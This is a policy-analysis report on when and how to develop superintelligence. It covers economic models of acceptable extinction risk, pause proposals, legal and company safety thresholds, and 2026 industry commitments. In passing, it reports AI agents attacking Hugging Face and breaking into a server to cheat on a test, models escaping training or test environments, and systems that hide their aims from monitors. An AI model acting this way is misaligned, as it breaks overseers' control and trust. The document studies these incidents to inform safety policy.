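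How long to wait depends on what people value. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the eight-month wait lengthens to 2.6 years if people discount later years of life at 3% a year. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once, but adding some reluctance to gamble with their lives brings the wait back up to 1.1 years. Older and sicker people have more reason to favour haste because they may not survive a long wait. If doctors could soon slow ageing without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks a delay of 50 years might make sense, because far fewer people would die during it.

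However, the model overstates the harm of short waits. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years but far too many early deaths. Only about 0.77% of people died in 2025. If the risk starts at 20% and progress cuts it by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. At the model's death rate, about 2% of humanity would lose the chance to benefit during that year, which roughly cancels the gain. At the actual rate, only about 0.6% would. Putting that rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years instead of months.

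Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. The best plan is then often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

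This plan to pause after development assumes that a system is harmless until its developers launch it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when the model behind most of the attack had not been publicly released. A pause is much less useful if the most dangerous moment comes during development.

#### Who gets to decide

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and notes that Bostrom's analysis leaves out anyone who cares about future generations.

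Bostrom acknowledges that last omission in the paper. In an online discussion, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it might be part of a better one. The 2026 results are therefore best read as measuring only what people now alive would lose through caution. Someone who also values later generations would have to weigh that loss against the much larger stakes in *Astronomical Waste*.

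### Jones on growth and longer lives

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. The 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so in this model they should use the AI.

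As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the 1% risk then costs as much as the growth is worth. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption is always worth the same, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would reach about 33%.
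- If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years. Consumption would rise by 57%, and the total risk would be 4%.

If the yearly risk were 2%, it would cost 12% of consumption from the start, and people should not use the AI at all. One extra percentage point of risk therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

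Jones's second model has a single danger at the moment people adopt the AI. It gives the largest risk they should accept:

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because wealth can improve a life only so much. The economic case for haste is much stronger if AI also lengthens lives by curing diseases, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

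Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This need not contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), because people who reject AI in Jones's model give up longer lives forever, whereas *Astronomical Waste* assumes that they can have the benefits later.

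Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 showed that a pause can be the best choice in some cases the original calculations had missed.

### Risks that a slowdown could create

A careful developer that pauses may let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 5% chance of killing everyone if it launches now and a 3% chance if it launches after a pause, while a rival's system has a 15% chance. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of launching first. According to Bostrom, the leading companies were only a few months apart in early 2026, so none could pause alone for long without being overtaken. That is an argument for slowing down jointly, as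 several AI executives proposed in 2026.

Better safety methods may not eliminate the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish developers who want to survive would accept even more. If such a developer learns how to make its system safer, it may launch sooner, which would offset some of the safety gain.

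Amodei argued in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if every company in a democracy stopped. But whether rivals would sign and obey an agreement to stop may be as hard to predict as whether an AI system would act against its developers. Training the largest models also takes huge numbers of chips, which inspectors could find more easily than software. Inspection would get harder if better algorithms let developers use fewer chips.

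A worldwide ban would need a body with the power to inspect computing anywhere and punish anyone who broke the rules. Bostrom warns that such a body might move the world towards totalitarianism. Exempting national security from the ban would shift AI work to armies, with less public scrutiny and perhaps a greater risk of coups that use AI. If either path led to a regime that nobody could ever remove, the ban would have caused the kind of permanent loss it was meant to prevent. Racing ahead might also concentrate power, since the winner could have a technology that no government or rival could match.

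A pause might also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose companies stop training larger models for five years, but each year better chips and algorithms double what companies can do with the same money. The first model after the pause could then use the equivalent of 32 times as much computing power, and society would have had no experience with the models in between. A pause that came too early might also discredit its supporters and make a later, more useful one harder to arrange.

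Bostrom considers these outcomes quite plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. Like a long list of ways AI might kill everyone, a long list of ways a pause might fail does not settle whether to pause. But it is a good reason to compare particular policies, because a three-month pause by the leading company has few of the dangers of a permanent global ban.

### Whether delay would make disease and cyberattack more dangerous

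Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, warns that a society too attached to precaution might block the technology it needed to survive another disaster. Bostrom hopes that a safe superintelligence could counter new biological weapons. If it could, delaying it would leave people exposed to those weapons for longer.

Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk over a century, 3.3% from engineered disease and 10% from AI, give a rough idea of how much risk a delay would add. If the disease risk is spread evenly over the century, delaying superintelligence by ten years adds about 0.33 percentage points, even assuming that superintelligence would have removed the disease risk completely. The delay would offset this if it removed a thirtieth of the risk from AI. If AI had made engineered disease five times as dangerous since 2020, the delay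 would have to remove about a sixth of the risk from AI.

The effect of a delay on smaller catastrophes depends on what people delay. If companies stopped building more capable models but everyone could still use existing ones, attackers would keep finding new ways to misuse them. But defenders would have the same tools, and time to update their software and replace older cryptography. A delay of a few years would probably lower the danger from cyberattack, unless a secret project kept building stronger systems that defenders could not study.

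A pause in AI development would give people time to prepare for disease outbreaks by stockpiling masks, building vaccine factories and setting up screening for synthetic genetic material, none of which needs a superintelligence. It would also delay the point when AI could help specialists design a disease worse than any known one. But natural epidemics would continue, and new vaccines might arrive later.

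Delaying superintelligence for decades could make people safer or less safe. If mirror bacteria become possible within 30 years, a delay that long could leave people without a superintelligence to design countermeasures. But a superintelligence might also enable someone to make mirror bacteria much sooner. A short delay seems likely to reduce both dangers if people spend the time on defences.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

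In May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that this priority might do harm. Legislators and researchers can address only so many problems, so focusing on a hypothetical superintelligence could draw attention from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers, or from pandemics and nuclear war.

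They also point out that rules against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the public release of AI models might help prevent a system from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make the industry less transparent and protect large companies from competition. Richards and colleagues accept some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority. They expect clear warning signs before the danger becomes real, because AI will depend on people until machines can run its whole supply chain.

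Causes inevitably compete to some extent for limited time and money, but Richards and colleagues do not measure how much attention the debate about extinction has taken from anything else. Americans gave extinction a low priority in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, which is weak evidence that the debate has not diverted much of the public's attention. But the public's priorities are a poor guide to how officials and researchers spend their time.

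Some spending serves both purposes. Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package would go to protection against biological threats, and that protection would save lives even if there were no danger of extinction. Richards and colleagues themselves expect research on detecting manipulation by AI to bring benefits soon. The objection is much stronger against measures that help only if a superintelligence will be built soon, such as a ban on training very large models.

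### When waiting keeps options open

The main reply to the case for haste is that people can end a delay but cannot reverse extinction. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until more is known. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best if some of its harm is irreversible.

Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or to have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a safe system would prevent half of all deaths. Launching now carries an average risk of 10%, or 820 million expected deaths. If developers instead test the system for a year, 31.5 million people die in that time whom a safe system could have saved. If the test reliably reveals the danger and developers then need ten more years to remove it, the expected toll of waiting is about 190 million, far lower than the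 toll of launching now. But if they learn nothing from the test and launch anyway, the expected toll is about 850 million, slightly higher than if they had not waited.

Learning from safety tests can also justify an earlier launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, regular tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers no longer have to hold back systems that keep passing the tests. The risk at launch rises slightly in that case, but people are better off overall.

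The case for waiting is weakest when researchers have no useful way to study the danger. Safety work on today's models may reveal little about a superintelligence built by different methods, and a capable system might behave well only during tests. Waiting also has little value if decision-makers would launch the system regardless of the test results.

Waiting can also remove the option to decide later. A company that pauses alone loses that option once a rival launches. An international ban might preserve it for longer, but Bostrom warns that a temporary ban could become permanent. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another decade of caution, and their successors might reason the same way.

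A delay also can't be fully reversed for everyone. People can lift a ban, but they can't bring back those who died while it was in force. A patient with a year to live would die before a ten-year pause ended, and for that patient the loss would be as permanent as extinction.

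## What caution requires against each danger

A precaution can lower either the probability of a disaster or the damage it does. If people can recover from the disaster, both kinds help. In the earlier example of a blackout in a country of 100 million people, the steeply rising toll reached 465,000 deaths after a month but only 28,000 after a week. Restoring power in a week instead of a month would therefore save as many lives in expectation as preventing 94% of the attacks that cause such blackouts. Nobody would be left to recover from extinction, so a precaution against it has to work before the last survivors die.

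### Learning from failures

A society that survives a failure can also learn from it. Investigators find flaws that nobody had imagined, and governments avoid paying for protection against dangers that turn out not to exist. But this approach lets the first victims come to harm, which is tolerable only if there are few of them.

Most cyberattacks suit this approach, because manual controls, offline records and spare transformers help even if nobody predicted how the attackers would get in.

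Responding after an attack works less well against epidemics, because a fast and very deadly disease might kill most of its victims before a vaccine arrived. Governments therefore also have reason to prevent attacks, for instance by requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

The right kind of caution depends on whether people could recover from the worst plausible failure, and all three fields include some failures they could recover from and some they could not. Mirror bacteria call for the kind of caution usually associated with superintelligence, because nobody could remove them from the world's soil and water once they had spread. But a company with backups can safely learn by trial and error from an AI agent that deletes the wrong files.

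If people couldn't recover from losing control of an AI system, developers have to show that the system is safe before anyone runs it where it could do irreversible harm. That requires evidence about what the system would do with more power than it had in any test.

### Small incidents as warnings

Loss of control might still give some warning. Amodei argues that the misaligned AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

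A small incident is a useful warning if the large one would have the same cause. Agents that break into a server to cheat on a test might later do something worse for the same reason. But a more capable system might hide its aims until it was too late to stop it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's training methods produce dangerous aims, and that only systems with dangerous aims cause incidents. If 80% of such systems would cause a visible incident within a year, a year without incidents lowers the chance of dangerous aims to about 5%. If the systems are good at hiding and only 10% would cause one, it lowers the chance only to about 18%. A year without incidents is therefore less reassuring when systems are better at deception, although an incident is still strong evidence of a problem.

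Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By the same reasoning, some of the lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence if it differs from them as much as they differ from those of 2023.

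Gradual loss of control might cause no such incident, so governments could instead track how many important decisions people still make and whether officials can reverse those made by AI systems.

### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Several laws and company policies define which AI dangers require special care. Companies often revise their policies, so the table gives the date of each version.

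| Law or policy | Size of harm | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in the bill lawmakers passed in 2025; later amendments brought the law close to California's | Weapons of the same four kinds; crimes by a model with little human involvement |
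| European Union's code of practice, July 2025 | No fixed number | Weapons of the same four kinds; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | No fixed number, but one level refers to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Biological and chemical weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated AI research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
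| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Severe harm", with no fixed number | Weapons of the same four kinds; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned systems that undermine human control |

California's threshold is 20,000 times lower than the million deaths that count as a catastrophe in this report. A low threshold makes sense for a law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents, because the burden is modest and small incidents may be informative.

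None of the six sets a separate standard for extinction. A 1% chance of 60 deaths and a 1% chance of extinction both exceed California's threshold, although the expected death tolls are 0.6 and 82 million. None of the six sets a maximum acceptable probability for a catastrophe either. Companies following the European code must define which risks they will accept, but they choose the level themselves.

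OpenAI's framework comes closest to accounting for failures that can't be repaired. For models at its highest capability level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The earlier safeguards matter if a system could escape before release. But the level depends on what a model can do, not on whether the harm could be repaired, so a model could reach it by enabling an attack that society would survive.

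In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares current AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He would require independent testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block the release of any model that failed. He thinks AI may later become more like nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

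He would lay the groundwork for such rules now but wait for the danger to become clearer before adopting them. That avoids badly aimed laws, but it relies on a warning arriving early enough for legislators to act.

### Risk levels in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries do state what risk of disaster is acceptable. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aviation regulators require each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

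If the world's roughly 440 reactors all only just met the nuclear benchmark, one core would be damaged about every 23 years. If each such accident killed 1,000 people, the average would be 44 deaths a year. Extinction would cause no more expected deaths than that only if its probability were below about 1 in 190 million a year. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100, works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, about 9,000 times that limit.

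This comparison counts only people now alive, so someone who also values future generations would want an even lower limit. But societies accept far more risk from some useful technologies. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and few voters want to ban them. A technology that cured most diseases might justify a higher limit than nuclear power does, especially if there were no safer way to get the same cures.

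It would also be very hard to show that an AI system met such a limit. Developers relying on testing alone need about 3n trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure in each trial is below 1 in n, so showing a risk below one in a million would take about three million trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the system would have to behave the same way whether or not it knew it was being tested.

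Aircraft engineers usually use calculation to show that a risk is as low as one in a billion. If a plane crashes only when three separate parts fail in the same hour, and each part fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash in a given hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. This works only if the failures are independent. Safeguards against a misaligned AI system might not fail independently, because the system might try to defeat all of them at once.

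Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, partly by how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines earned their safety record by investigating crashes for decades. Their approach is a good model for AI failures that people can survive, but a system that could kill everyone would have to be safe the first time.

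### Proposals to slow or limit AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

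The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do. It would not restrict existing chatbots. But it is short and leaves open how anyone would enforce the ban, how close to superintelligence a company could get, and how much agreement would be enough.

#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan asks for less. He wants to slow the improvement of AI, not stop it, in three steps:

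1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

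Some regulators place their own supervisors inside banks, which is a precedent for placing evaluators inside companies. The evaluators make the other steps more credible, because companies have little reason to slow down if they cannot tell whether their rivals have done the same.

ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

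Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators similar access and told people not to wait for legislation. But Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman said pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

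Amodei accepts that competition with China limits the plan, because Chinese projects will overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. If the lead is six months, democratic countries acting alone could give researchers at most six extra months. The year or two he hopes for might require a longer lead or an agreement with China.

#### OpenAI's limits on capability

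In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better predictions mean a lower score. In general:

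perplexity = e^L

Here L, the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next word.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

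This goes further than most company policies because it treats loss of control as a reason to stop at a given level. But Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company can decide when to move on, but too harsh if outsiders judge the safeguards.

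#### Whether perplexity is a good yardstick

Training has two main stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and later training, in which it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI's own data show little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

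Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Models read text in pieces, and companies cut it up differently. If one company's pieces are twice as long as another's, its model will score 16 when the other company's equally good model scores 4, because predicting one long piece means predicting two of the shorter pieces at once.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Models that anyone can download still improved at the same perplexity, about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If a limit had the same effect on the leading companies, a year's progress would take almost two years. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other methods.

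Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures, offered to work on shared measures and said that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model after pretraining for succeeding at tasks. Such training can teach a model to cheat, as it did the agent in the boat race, so a limit on pretraining alone might slow AI progress but make it less safe.

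Perplexity is still useful despite these weaknesses, because outsiders could notice a sudden improvement in pretraining before a company finished a model. But a binding limit would also need tests of the finished system, including tests of whether it could deceive its monitors or do AI research by itself.

### Bans, resilience and opposition to regulation

Some researchers think slowing down is not enough. Krueger (2026), a professor at the University of Montreal, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in about five years unless people change course, and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI because, in his view, other measures would not lower the risk to an acceptable level. He also says other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But even someone who put the chance of extinction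 at 60% should give full weight to the 40% chance of survival, because vaccines and backup power supplies would still save lives in that case.

A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check. A worked example on the website Keep the Future Human sets limits of 10^27 calculations for training a system and 10^20 calculations a second for running it. If each chip does 10^15 calculations a second, 100,000 chips at full speed would reach the speed limit, and would take almost four months to reach the training limit. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, but governments would have to lower the limits as algorithms improved.

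In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law would bind American companies, but a worldwide ban would require other countries to adopt similar measures.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They argue for strengthening the defences that attackers would have to overcome, and warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create new points of failure. In November 2025, OpenAI combined both approaches, recommending shared safety standards and public oversight as well as a society better able to withstand harm from AI, as reported in Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025).

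Resilience is an excellent response to most cyberattacks and epidemics. It could also make a takeover less likely, since an AI system would find it harder to seize power in a country with well-defended computers, manual controls and rapid detection of new diseases. But it offers little protection if the system can study the defences and defeat them all, and none after extinction. Resilience makes most sense as the main policy for someone who thinks a system that capable is unlikely.

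Others oppose any new rules. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued in September 2026 that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of the companies but draws a different conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, and he thinks regulation can change companies' incentives. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race while asking to slow it down, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. This is a good reason to have someone other than the companies enforce limits, whatever the companies' motives.

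### What had been done by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
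- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that oversees the other three.

Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so these small incidents influenced policy. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

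The companies also took steps of their own. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an agent broke out of its closed training environment. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to.

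Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. If a company produced such a model every three months and each one helped build the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%. This delay would give evaluators some time to find problems but do little to slow a rapid acceleration in AI research.

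These delays partly answer Sacks's challenge, because the companies gave up time in a close race though no law required it. But the delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control over the pace of development. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules than the federal government in most areas.

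The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help both governments learn from failures they survive. As of early December, there was no international limit on AI capability, and the leading companies had not agreed on a shared limit. California's AI law was in force and New York's was due to take effect in January, but both rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports, and neither requires a developer to prove that a superintelligence would be safe before building it.
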